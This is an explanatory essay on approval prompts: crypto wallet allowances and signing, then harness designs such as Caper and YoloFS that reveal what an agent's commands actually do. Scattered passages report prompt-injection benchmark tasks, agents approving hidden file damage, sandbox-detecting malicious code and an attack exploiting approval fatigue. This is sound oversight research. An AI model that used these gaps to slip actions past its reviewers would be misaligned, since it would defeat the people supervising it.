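The token's contract rejects any withdrawal that exceeds either the allowance *A* or the balance *B*, so the app can take at most min(*A*, *B*) without a new signature. An exact allowance would be 100, while an "unlimited" one is usually the largest number the contract can store, 2²⁵⁶ − 1, which has 78 digits.

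| | Allowance of 100 | Unlimited allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at the start | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Amount the app takes for the exchange | 100 | 100 |
| Balance after the exchange | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Remaining allowance | 0 | Practically unlimited |
| Amount the app could still withdraw | 0 | 4,900 |
| The same, if the person later receives 2,000 tokens | 0 | 6,900 |

The exchange goes the same way in both cases, so the person would see no sign of the difference that day. The unlimited allowance stays in force afterward and also covers tokens the person acquires later. To end it, the person has to send another transaction that sets the allowance to zero, and pay a fee.

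Apps ask for unlimited allowances because every approval costs a fee and takes another click. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, found that 60% of the 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021 were unlimited. They also tested 22 popular apps and nine wallets. All the apps asked for an unlimited allowance. Only five of the 31 apps and wallets let the user change the amount, and only three explained what an approval was.

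The exchange and the lasting allowance need separate decisions under the test proposed earlier, because a reasonable person could want one without the other and the token's contract already accepts an allowance of any amount. Some of these interfaces have probably improved since 2021, but unlimited approvals were still common years later. *Wallet Probe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) reports more than 1.1 million of them on Ethereum in the year to April 2025.

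A dishonest app can use the allowance to steal. In 2020 an app called UniCat promised high returns to people who deposited a token called UNI, then took more than $140,000 worth from its users. An unlimited allowance let it take even tokens they had never deposited. An allowance given to an honest app can be dangerous too. In February 2021 an attacker exploited a flaw in an app called Furucombo and took over $15 million in tokens that users had approved for it. Those users may have been right to trust the app's makers, but their permission also worked for whoever gained control of the app.

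### Several calls in one confirmation

Confirming an approval and then an exchange is tedious, so Ethereum's developers created a way to combine them. *EIP-5792* (Salem, Rosario and colleagues, 2022) defines a request in which an app sends the wallet a list of calls. If the user confirms, the wallet sends the calls in the given order. If the user rejects the request, the wallet must send none. MetaMask, one of the most widely used wallets, describes its support for such batches in *Batch Transactions with EIP-5792*.

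A batched wallet request is the closest parallel to a bundled approval of an agent's action. The app chooses what to group, and the person gives one answer for everything. Someone who wants the exchange but not an unlimited allowance has to refuse both, much like the Apple shareholders who wanted only some of the company's four changes. But the wallet receives every call in the batch as a separate item, while a harness that receives "Run the release script" has no such list. Even the wallet's list can be incomplete, because each contract may call others that the batch doesn't mention.

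A batch can also narrow a permission while asking the user fewer questions. If one click can approve exactly 100 tokens and spend them straight away, the app no longer needs an unlimited allowance to save the user a second click. Similarly, a harness could give an agent access to a package registry for a single publication and withdraw that access in the same step.

This only works reliably if the calls succeed or fail together. The standard doesn't require that unless the wallet has promised it, and other people's transactions may run between the calls. The approval could go through and the exchange then fail, leaving the app with an allowance and the user with nothing in return. When a prompt presents several effects as one unit, people may wrongly expect a failed action to have changed nothing.

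EIP-7702, a 2025 change to Ethereum, lets ordinary accounts batch many calls into one transaction. The owner signs an authorisation that links the account to the code of an existing contract, which can then carry out the calls. The link stays in place until the owner changes it, and malicious code can empty the account. Verichains' *EIP-7702* warns that attackers can use a batch for operations "that a user would never individually approve". According to Four Pillars, phishing with such batches took about $2.5 million in August 2025, which is small compared with the $84 million lost to wallet phishing over the whole year.

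Some developers had expected this to be hard to explain to users. In *EIP-7702*, a forum discussion of the design, one participant objected to a proposal that users sign two messages at once, saying it would be very hard to explain safely.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit were making a routine transfer from a cold wallet, used for secure long-term storage, to a hot wallet, used for everyday payments. Several people had to review the transaction and sign it on hardware wallets, which are separate devices that hold the signing keys.

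According to Four Pillars, the attackers, a hacking group called Lazarus, had earlier broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose website Bybit used to prepare these transactions. They altered the site so that Bybit's signers saw a normal transfer, but the request that reached the signing devices replaced the code controlling the cold wallet with malicious code that gave the attackers control. The attackers then took about 400,000 ether, worth $1.5 billion, in the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

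The hardware wallets couldn't show the request in a form the signers could understand, so they relied on the website's description. In O'Neill's terms, they consented to a transfer, but their signatures authorised a takeover. Requiring several signatures didn't help, because everyone relied on the same false description. A company that asks two employees to approve an agent's riskier actions could have the same problem if both read only the agent's summary.

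Unlike in this case, the release script's description is incomplete rather than false, and the emails go out without an attack. But both cases depend on a gap between the description a person reads and the action they authorise. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network's development, aims to close this gap, a goal Bruikman (2026) calls "What You See Is What You Sign" in *Clear Signing*.

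### Do people decide better when the wallet explains the request?

Qin and Duan first showed 30 people eight simulated signing requests. Twelve people (40.0%) signed an unlimited allowance and 13 (43.3%) signed an ordinary one, although participants rated the risk of the unlimited request at 4.3 out of 5 and the ordinary one at 2.9. But fewer than half signed even a routine login. Participants lost nothing by refusing a simulated request, so these rates are weak evidence of what people would do when they needed the app.

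The main experiment had 128 participants, who had all used a wallet before. Half saw a copy of MetaMask's standard screen. For the other half, the researchers added a panel with a plain-language summary, highlighted the important details and labelled the risk as green, yellow or red. Everyone decided on the same six requests.

| Request | Researchers' risk rating | Signed with the standard screen | Signed with the explanation |
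|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Exchange tokens or move them to another blockchain | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Grant an unlimited allowance | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Participants who saw the explanation judged 84.2% of requests correctly on average, compared with 67.9% for those who saw the standard screen. Qin and Duan report an effect size of 0.86, meaning the gap was 0.86 times the typical spread between people. The explanation also seemed to make the task easier. Participants rated its mental demand at 42.6 on a standard workload scale with the explanation and 67.8 with the standard screen. The effect size for this difference was 0.73.

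With the explanation, people signed fewer of the dangerous requests and more of the harmless ones, so it didn't simply make them more cautious. But they also signed fewer of the legitimate exchanges. Some complained that a "medium" label came without a reason, so they may have refused because they didn't know what the problem was. If they had been using real money and had wanted to make the exchange, they might have ignored the label instead.

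The experiment also can't show whether participants understood the requests or just followed the risk labels. Participants mentioned these labels more than any other feature, and one called the coloured warnings "the first thing I look at". Harmless requests had green labels and dangerous ones had red, so participants could nearly get the answer from the colour alone. A wallet that could always label requests correctly might not need to ask users about most of them. A wrong label could have serious effects, and one participant thought a wrong explanation would be worse than none.

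The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports 64 people in each group, but the percentages in the table fit groups of 52 and 51, and several of the statistical tests imply about 103 people in total. It gives an effect size of 0.86 for accuracy, but its averages and spreads imply about 1.6. The text puts both groups above 85% accuracy on low- and medium-risk requests, yet people with the standard screen signed only about 60% of the low-risk ones. The explanation probably helped, because the groups differed greatly on unlimited allowances and harmless requests, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

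Even with the standard screen, about 63% of participants refused the unlimited allowance, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But Qin and Duan had told participants the study's aims, and a third of the requests were dangerous, so participants were probably more alert than usual.

### Warnings that depend on the form of a request

Many wallets try to warn users about dangerous requests. Hu and colleagues tested 39 popular browser extensions (34 wallets and five security checkers) and found that 29 failed to warn about some forms of approval. Twenty-six missed approvals that used less common functions. Twenty missed differences in meaning. For example, an extension might warn about a function named for approving everything but not about an ordinary approval for the largest possible amount.

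The researchers' software looked for words such as "warning" and "risk" in screenshots, so it measured whether a warning appeared, not whether anyone would understand it. The researchers reported the problems to the wallets' makers, who had fixed 26 issues of various kinds by the time of the paper, so the count of 29 is probably out of date. But a wallet that recognises only certain functions will still miss others with the same effect.

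### Simulating a transaction

A wallet can simulate a transaction instead of recognising its functions by name. It runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state, without sending it, and lists the resulting balance changes. For the exchange, it might show that the user will lose 100 tokens and receive 0.03 ether. The simulation also runs any calls that one contract makes to another, so the list includes the balance changes they cause. This is similar to running an agent's command in a sandbox first.

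But Hu and colleagues found that in all ten extensions with a simulator, the simulated result could differ from the actual one. Each extension simulated one transaction at a time, but another person's transaction might run first and change the price. The researchers call this an inherent limitation because no simulator can know every transaction that will run before the user's.

A malicious contract can also behave differently in a simulation than in the real transaction. The researchers found 26 contracts that could do this, and two wallets, MetaMask and Rabby, displayed simulation results that such contracts could manipulate. After the researchers reported this, both wallets stopped showing results for transactions that depend on conditions the simulator can't predict. Users get less information as a result, but this is safer than showing them a false preview, provided the wallet makes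 clear that the preview is missing.

A list of balance changes also omits some important effects. Granting an unlimited allowance doesn't move any tokens, so the simulated balance stays the same, and the wallet has to list permission changes too. A trial run of the release script would likewise have to list the nightly job, because scheduling it doesn't publish anything right away.

Simulating a transaction can't protect people whose computer is compromised. Developers at Radiant Capital, a lending service, checked a transaction in a simulator and on Safe's website before signing it. Attackers had put malware on a developer's machine, so both checks looked normal while the request that reached the signing device gave the attackers control of Radiant's contracts.

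### Clear signing

Clear signing relies on a description written in advance instead of a prediction. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a file that specifies how wallets should display calls to a contract. The file identifies the contract, states each function's purpose in plain language and sets the format for its inputs. A wallet can then turn the template "Send {value} to {to}" into "Send 100 USDT to" followed by the recipient's name. For allowances, the file can set a threshold above which the wallet displays "Unlimited" instead of a 78-digit number.

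For a batch, a wallet can join the descriptions with "and", so that the user reads in one sentence that they are approving an app to spend 1,000 tokens and exchanging those tokens for at least a certain amount of ether. The sentence discloses the side effect, but the user still has to approve or reject everything in it together. The standard also allows wallets to shorten a very long sentence if users can expand it, so the last steps of a large batch might be hidden when the user approves it.

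Calls inside other calls are harder to display. If the wallet can't find a description for the inner call, it may show a hash, a short code computed from the data that doesn't tell a person what the call does. The wallet might then describe the outer action clearly while the part that matters stays unreadable.

The standard works only if the descriptions are correct. Castillo and colleagues expect app developers to write them, since they know their contracts best, so the party asking for permission also writes the explanation. A dishonest developer could describe a withdrawal as a reward. A description can also become outdated, because many contracts keep the same address when their owners replace the code. The standard asks developers to update the file if the functions change, but new code could keep the same functions and make them do something different.

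Anyone can contribute descriptions to a public registry, and independent reviewers can sign statements that a description is accurate. Each wallet then decides which reviewers to trust. Sourcify, which helps develop the standard, stresses that being listed doesn't mean a description is safe or approved. Four Pillars points out that reviewers have no explicit financial incentive, and that wallets that trust different reviewers may show the same transaction differently.

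Clear signing would have stopped the Bybit theft only if the signers' hardware wallets had shown, on their own screens, that the request replaced the code of Bybit's wallet, and if the signers had read those screens during a routine transfer. A description on the altered website would not have helped, because the attackers controlled what it displayed.

### Adoption in 2026

Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, started the standard, and the Ethereum Foundation now looks after the registry. The official launch was on 12 May 2026. Five days earlier, according to Four Pillars, the registry held 346 descriptions from 44 projects. The projects included some of the most heavily used, such as the exchange Uniswap and the issuer of the USDT token, but the descriptions covered only a small fraction of the contracts in use. Developers can add a description without changing an existing contract, so coverage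 could grow quickly if they have a reason to write one.

Wallets also have to support the standard. Sourcify lists working implementations from Ledger, Trezor and Ambire. MetaMask belongs to the group developing the standard but isn't on that list. Sourcify is asking wallet makers what holds them back, including whether they distrust the registry, worry about security or have other priorities. It calls the standard "not a silver bullet" because wallets need a simple format, which can't express everything a contract might do. Still, it suggests the format could handle perhaps 99% of cases.

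Ledger has gone beyond encouraging developers to write readable descriptions and now requires them in apps for earning returns on cryptocurrency. Its *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts* says that Ledger will reject an app if even one of its calls lacks a description. This gives developers a strong reason to write descriptions, but it also gives more power to whoever decides which descriptions count. *ERC-8283*, which proposes a registry on the blockchain itself, warns that the current registry could become a bottleneck if wallets begin to block requests without descriptions.

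Such a rule would be harder to apply to agents. Thousands of people may call the same contract, so one careful description can serve them all. But an agent often writes a command or a short program for a single task, and the harness has to ask for approval before anyone has reviewed a description of it.

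## How can a system find the effects before it asks?

When nobody has described a command's effects in advance, the harness has to work them out, and the command's text may not be enough. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and then rebuilds the program. The build tool `make` reads its instructions from the project's Makefile. The instructions for "clean" delete only the `build/` folder in one project, but in another they delete `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the project's history. The request and the command are the same in both projects, so someone who sees only those can't tell whether the command will delete the source code.

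To find out, the harness could read the Makefile or try to predict what the command will do. It could also run the command on a copy of the project, or run it and hold the changes back until someone reviews them.

### Reading the command and the files it calls

The fastest checkers look only at the command. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes one that scores a command by its structure, the program it starts, the files it touches and its resemblance to known attacks, and sends only borderline cases to a model. Reading a system file such as `/etc/os-release` gets a low score, and adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which runs when someone logs in, gets a high one. In the main test, the checker took about two milliseconds per command and raised a false alarm on 0.91% of harmless commands. Based on its other scores, it caught about three quarters of the dangerous ones. But it judges each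 command in isolation, so it would give `make clean` the same score in both projects.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, describes an analyser that also opens the scripts a command calls. It is part of a prototype that aims to show people the real action instead of the agent's summary of it. The analyser works in four steps:

1. It strips out padding and decodes text that someone may have encoded to hide a command.
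2. It looks for security-relevant facts: network connections, running downloaded code, reading credentials, irreversible deletion, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the project.
3. If the command runs a local script, as `python3 deploy.py` does, it reads the script and looks for the same facts there.
4. If it can't tell what something does, it labels the action "uninspectable" and asks the person.

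The analyser also tracks where files came from. If the agent wrote a script earlier in the session, the analyser reuses the verdict it reached then. If a file came from the internet, the analyser treats running it as running downloaded code.

The analyser lets an action go ahead without a prompt only if it can positively identify the action as harmless, which requires a list of tools it trusts. Weng measured the effect of that list on two public catalogues compiled by others. GTFOBins collects ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The analyser passed 10.0% of them without a prompt, every one through a trusted tool. The other catalogue, tldr, has 28,798 examples of normal use. The analyser marked 87.0% of these as uninspectable, nearly always because the tool wasn't on the list.

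If someone adds the archiving program tar to the list, everyday archiving stops triggering prompts. But tar can also start other programs, and any misuse that the analyser doesn't recognise passes silently. Removing tar has the opposite effect. More detailed rules can reduce both unnecessary prompts and silent passes for a particular tool. Weng cut the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by adding a check for writes outside the project and broadening two other checks. But somebody has to write such rules for each kind of misuse, and Weng argues that software that only reads commands can be adjusted to reduce one error at the expense of the other but can't avoid the trade-off.

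Both headline figures probably overstate the errors a developer would see. Of the 133 silent passes, 85 only wrote to temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and 8 were harmless basic operations such as creating a folder. Weng considers 21 to be real gaps in the analysis, such as a text editor that lets its user start other commands. The tldr catalogue covers 6,503 tools, and each example counts once. A developer's agent mostly repeats a few dozen common commands, which a modest list could cover.

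The analyser flagged 1,197 of the misuse commands but identified a specific danger in only 405, and the second number matters more for bundled approvals. For the other 792, the person would get a useful warning that the software couldn't explain the command, but the warning wouldn't name any side effect.

### Predicting the effects

Some tools offer a dry run, which describes what they would do without doing it. With the option `-n`, make prints its instructions instead of carrying them out. In the dangerous project, `make -n clean` would print the line that deletes `src/` and `.git/`, and the harness could put that line in the prompt. But if the Makefile starts a script, the dry run prints only the script's name. Some instructions also still run with this option, according to the GNU make manual. For example, a line that calls make again runs in full, including anything else on that line,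 so a harness can't treat every dry run as safe.

Terraform, a program for managing cloud infrastructure, has a much more thorough preview. The user writes a configuration file describing the servers, databases and other objects that should exist. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan step reads the current state of those objects, compares it with the configuration, and lists the changes that would make the two match. By default, the apply step produces a new plan and asks for approval before changing anything. A developer about to destroy a database this way would see it in the list.

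This works because Terraform starts from a description of the desired result and calculates the changes itself. The release script from the earlier example is a series of commands, so it has no preview unless its author writes one, and that preview could leave out the same steps as the prompt. HashiCorp warns that even Terraform's list can become outdated if other people change the system after an early preview, and it advises users to check the final plan again before applying it. Users can also turn off the step that reads the current state, which makes planning faster but can make the plan wrong.

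When a command has no dry run, a model can guess its effects. In ToolEmu, an early example that Ruan and colleagues presented in 2024, a language model simulated the tools by generating plausible results for each call, so researchers could look for risky behaviour without building every tool. This suits testing, where any realistic result will do. It is less suitable for approvals because, as *Shall We Approve?* points out, the model's prediction may differ from what the code does. A model that relied on the usual meaning of "clean" without reading the Makefile would predict the loss of `build/` in both projects.

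Predictions also get worse for later steps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could predict whether an agent's current and later actions would break safety rules. Several models missed a much larger share of the risks after the first step. Their overall accuracy often stayed fairly high because most actions are harmless, so a model can score well by predicting no risk.

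Zhao and colleagues also let the predictions block actions. In office-style computer tasks, this raised the safety scores of all four agents they tested, but three of the four completed less of their work, and the average task required processing about six times as much text. When the researchers replaced one agent's predictions with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its task completion score fell by 10.5. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, whatever the prediction contains. In some recorded runs, a prediction of no risk reassured an agent, and it went ahead without checking. A person who reads "deletes old build files" in an approval prompt could easily approve the action without checking too.

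### Running the command in a snapshot

Running a command on a copy lets the system observe its effects instead of guessing them. Programmers had tools for this long before AI agents. Mbox, from the computer science laboratory MIT CSAIL, ran a program on a layered file system, so the program appeared to change files while the real ones stayed the same. The user then saw a summary of changed files and network connections and could choose which changes to keep. A simpler tool called maybe intercepted a command's file changes, reported them to the command as successful, listed them for the user, and offered to run the command again for real. Kitt (2016) warns in the tool's manual page, *maybe(1)*, against using it on untrusted code, because it blocks only a few system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to another computer.

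Caper, the system that *Shall We Approve?* presents, applies this idea to each shell command that an agent proposes:

1. **Snapshot.** Caper saves the state of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project.
2. **Traced run.** The command runs inside the container with the network off and a time limit. A tracing program records the system calls of the command and of every program it starts. Caper holds back the output, so the agent hasn't seen any of it yet.
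3. **Effects report.** Software turns the trace into a short list of what the command did. The target length is 4 KiB and the maximum is 8 KiB, or roughly 8,000 characters.
4. **Decision.** A separate AI model gets the user's task, the conversation, the command and the effects report, and either allows or blocks the command.
5. **Commit or rollback.** If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and releases the output, so the command doesn't have to run again. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to look for a safer approach.

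Most of the design work went into the report, because even a simple command can produce tens of kilobytes of trace. Caper first removes the activity the shell causes every time it runs. It then keeps lasting file changes, attempted connections and anything the command printed. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. When data could have left through a connection or the output, the report lists the files the same process had read beforehand. It also lists any credentials the command read, even if no connection or output followed, but never includes the secrets themselves. If the list is still too long, Caper groups files by folder and then replaces them with counts. It also states how many events it omitted.

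In one test, an agent proposed running `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, apparently to check which packages the project needed. The effects report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and had tried to connect to three outside addresses. The model blocked the command. No file in the project had changed, so comparing the files before and after would have shown nothing. Caper reduced 165 KB of trace to 3.4 KB in this case.

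### How Caper compared with other systems

The researchers used two sets of tasks. One, SABER, has 682 tasks that an agent can complete with shell commands alone. Each includes a legitimate request and a specific way to cause harm, such as leaking a password. In some tasks, a file contains planted instructions. In others, the agent could make a mistake by itself, or the user's own request is dangerous because of the project's current state.

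The other set, YoloFS-Ext, resembles the release script more closely. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. The harmful step may be in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe task is always a mistake.

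| System | What it relies on | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, hidden harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| CARE | Command text | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | Request, history and command | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Request and command | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | Request and command | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
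| YoloFS | File changes, shown to the agent | 21.2% | 35.3% | None |
| Claude Code's automatic reviewer | User's messages and tool calls | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | Observed effects | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | Observed effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

On the hidden-harm tasks, the systems that judge text generally couldn't distinguish a dangerous tool from its twin. Claude Code's reviewer blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 3.9% of the twins. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 1.0% of the twins. TS-Guard did worse than no approval. It blocked 39% of the commands in these tasks but seldom the harmful one, so it may have stopped agents from inspecting the tools before running them.

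Some details make the comparison less exact than the table suggests:

- The SABER rates cover only tasks that received a verdict for every system, apparently about 580 of the 682.
- The researchers revised SABER's scoring rules to remove false positives. With the original rules, 9.0% of Caper's tasks ended in harm, and the best existing system had 16.0%.
- They ran Claude Code's reviewer with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's own, so its rows don't measure the product that people use.
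- Each system attempted each task once.

None of this seems likely to reverse the result for hidden harm, where the gap between Caper and the text-based systems is enormous.

However, agents safely completed fewer SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without any approval (57.4%), because with Caper they more often stopped or asked for help. The snapshot and tracing added about half a second to an allowed command, and the model's decision took about three seconds.

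One experiment compared prediction with observation. When Caper's approver had no information about effects, 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the twins. The researchers then had the same model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, and predict the effects. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every twin with a compiled program, which the model couldn't read. With observed effects, harm was 7.8% and the approver blocked 1.0% of the twins. The difference in harm between prediction and observation was only four tasks and could be chance. Prediction was enough to prevent most of the harm, but the approver needed observed effects to recognize which commands were safe.

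The report didn't make up for a weak approver. With a less capable model as approver, reporting the observed effects reduced the share of twins that were blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model apparently approved deletions that the report showed.

Some successful blocks led the agent to do what the user had asked without the side effect, so nobody had to accept or refuse the whole bundle. In one task, a user asked for `make migrate`, which updated the database but also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because data was disappearing without a backup. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. In another task, a compiled deployment tool also overwrote a source file, so after the block the agent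 copied the files to their destination itself.

Caper's approver is an AI model, so these results don't show how people would use the report. The median report on SABER was 0.9 KB, perhaps 150 words, which is short for a model but long compared with today's one-line prompts. The report also contains technical details, such as process names and error codes, that many users wouldn't understand.

### Staging changes for later review

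Caper needs a decision after every command, whereas a staging file system lets the agent keep working and leaves the person's decision until the end. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, designed one called YoloFS after examining 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of the reports, an approval prompt that didn't explain the effects contributed to the problem. Of the cases with harm or a demonstrated attack where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent losses. People are more likely to report disasters than minor mishaps, so the true share is probably lower.

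YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's files. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and shows the agent the new version, while the original stays in place. After each command, it takes a snapshot and gives the agent a summary of what changed. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong, but it can't commit anything itself. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and decides whether to commit them.

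Git also records versions but protects less. It tracks only selected files inside a project, and in 42% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed for impact, the harm reached files outside the project. An agent can also delete the Git history itself, as the dangerous `make clean` does.

Once a program has read a secret, a review at the end can't undo it, so YoloFS pauses a command when it tries to open a file that the user's rules don't already cover. Suppose an agent runs `cargo build`, which builds a program written in Rust, and a malicious package tries to read the user's private login key. YoloFS asks whether to allow access to the key, whereas an ordinary prompt would have asked about `cargo build`. The user can therefore refuse that one effect and let the build continue.

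Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In eight, the agent noticed the damage in the summary and undid it. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to belong to the task. For instance, it accepted the changes when a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held those changes back, so a user could have rejected them. But no users took part, and changes that look normal to an agent may also look normal to a person.

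YoloFS also needed fewer answers from the user, averaging 0.4 per task across 112 routine file tasks, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Success rates were almost equal (99% and 98%). A program acted as the user and always chose "don't ask again" where possible, so people might face more prompts.

In the tests with Caper, 35.3% of the 102 hidden-harm tasks ended in harm under YoloFS. Harm occurred in only three of the 66 tasks where the agent undid something, but in 33 of the 36 where it undid nothing. *Shall We Approve?* concludes that someone other than the agent should judge the effects before they become permanent. YoloFS leaves the last decision to the user, but the researchers scored the files as they stood before the user's review, so the user would still have to catch the damage in 35.3% of the tasks.

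The final review can become a bundled approval too. After an agent has worked for an hour, the user may have to commit, discard or leave for later the changes to 60 files as a group. A user who wants all but one of the changes needs a way to exclude that one before committing the rest. Mbox's selective commits would help if the files don't depend on one another.

### Effects that can still escape notice

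Zhong and colleagues limit YoloFS to files, so a command that sends data to an outside service takes effect at once. This may explain why YoloFS did no better on SABER than having no approval step, since some SABER tasks involved leaked credentials. Caper avoids the problem by turning the network off, but it can't observe what the service would have done.

The release script's first step pushes code to the shared repository, which fails without a network. If the script stops at the first error, as many do, the effects report will show one failed connection and nothing about the emails, the deletion or the nightly job. Caper suggests sending the traffic to a stand-in server that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. The script could then get further, though it might still stop if it expects the registry to confirm the new version. The harness would also have to run the script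 again with the real network to publish the release.

| Step of the release script | What reading the script can reveal | What a traced run with the network off can reveal | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the code | The command and its destination | A failed connection | Automated jobs that the push starts on the server |
| Publish the package | The command | A failed connection, if the script gets that far | Who will install it |
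| Email 2,400 subscribers | A request to a mail service | A failed connection | The number of recipients, if the service stores the list |
| Delete the test database | The command | A missing file, or a failed connection if the database is on another computer | Whether colleagues still use it |
| Schedule the nightly job | The schedule | A new entry in the schedule | What the job will publish on later nights |

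Several recent designs extend staging to outside services. *Cordon* (2026) holds external effects back until the system has checked the whole task, then releases them. After that, the system can't assume it can simply undo them. *Atomix* (2026) uses the example of booking a trip. A traveller can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel for a fee, but can't recall the confirmation email, so the system has to hold the email back from the start. For the release script, a queue like this could also supply the missing fact, because the harness could count the 2,400 emails it was holding. This would work only if the script sent its mail through the queue rather than directly through the mail service.

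Undoing an effect may not undo what followed from it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this "phantom compensation". A developer could withdraw the published package, but the copies that strangers had already installed would remain. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that the services themselves should change, because most were designed for people who send a few deliberate requests. A service could treat each request as tentative until the client confirms it, or label everything it does for a task with that task's identifier so that it can reverse it all together. A harness could then preview the push, the publication and the emails, but only if the repository, the registry and the mail service all adopted such a system.

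Deferred effects are a problem even without a network. The trace of the release script would include the creation of the nightly job, and Caper's approver is instructed to consider anything a command sets up to run later. But the job hasn't run yet. The harness could run it once in a snapshot, but a colleague may change the code next week, and the job will publish whatever is there at the time. A command can also behave differently on another day. If the script emails subscribers only on Fridays, a trial on Thursday will show no emails. Malicious code could wait for a later day, or detect that it is in a sandbox and do nothing harmful there. Neither of the benchmarks for Caper includes an attacker who adapts to it.

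Finally, a trace may not contain the event that matters. Caper traces only the command and the programs it starts. A database server is usually already running, so if the release script tells the server to delete the test database, the trace shows only a connection to it. The report can also leave out important detail. When the researchers removed the changed lines and left only file names and sizes, the number of overwriting tasks that ended in harm rose from three to ten. Caper includes those lines only for small text files, so if a script replaced every customer's address in a database, the report could show just one modified file of the same size. Caper also checks only shell commands, so if the agent sends the 2,400 emails through a connected mail app, Caper neither runs that call in the snapshot nor reports its effects.

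## Which effects should be shown together, and how?

Even if a harness could find every effect of every command, its designers would still have to choose between asking about each effect separately and listing all of an action's effects in one prompt. Separate prompts let people refuse one effect and approve the rest, but they require more attention.

### What splitting costs

A rough calculation can help weigh these two considerations. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions with five effects each, and one of the 100 effects, chosen at random, is harmful. Bundling each action's effects produces 20 prompts, and splitting them produces 100.

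Suppose the person refuses a dangerous item 17% of the time in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. With splitting, the harmful effect has an even chance of appearing in the first 50, so the person refuses it this often:

½ × 17% + ½ × 5% = 11%

With bundling, all 20 prompts are among the first 50, but the harmful effect appears next to four others, or the prompt leaves it out altogether. Suppose this multiplies the chance of a refusal by a fraction *q*. The person then refuses the harmful effect *q* × 17% of the time, and splitting does better only if

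*q* × 17% < 11%, or *q* < 0.65.

If the prompt doesn't mention the harmful effect, as with the release script, *q* is close to zero and splitting is much better. If the prompt lists all five effects so clearly that people notice the harmful one almost as often as they would if it were shown alone, splitting reduces safety. So it may be worth improving a harness's existing prompts before adding more.

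The threshold also depends on the length of the session. With ten actions, splitting produces only 50 prompts, so it takes more time but causes no refusals. With 50 actions, splitting produces 250 prompts and a refusal rate of 7.4%, so it does better only if *q* is below 0.44. With 200 actions, the threshold is higher, at 0.70, because most of the bundled prompts also come after the first 50.

The calculation depends on these assumptions:

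- When the harness splits the effects, it finds and describes every one of them.
- A separate effect is as easy to recognise as the commands in Anthropic's study, which were plainly dangerous.
- Refusals depend only on how many prompts came before, and they drop suddenly at prompt 50. The real decline was probably gradual.
- The earlier prompts cause the drop. Otherwise, splitting would cost time but not attention.
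- Refusing harmless effects costs nothing. In practice, refusing a bundle also stops its four harmless effects, which counts in favour of splitting.

Even in the best case, five out of six harmful effects get through, so neither design is good protection on its own.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a similar trade-off with a gradual decline, using 125 actions of a coding agent. In one version, the simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. 57% of the dangerous actions went through when the software sent every action to this reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores. These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, so they aren't evidence about real people, but they show that the argument doesn't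 need a sudden drop at prompt 50.

Turan's simulation also suggests that attackers could exploit a system that requires approval too often. An attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time when the software required approval for about 88% of routine actions, and never when it required approval for about 26%. Splitting approvals by effect could make this attack easier, because a single malicious command could have dozens of trivial effects, each with its own prompt.

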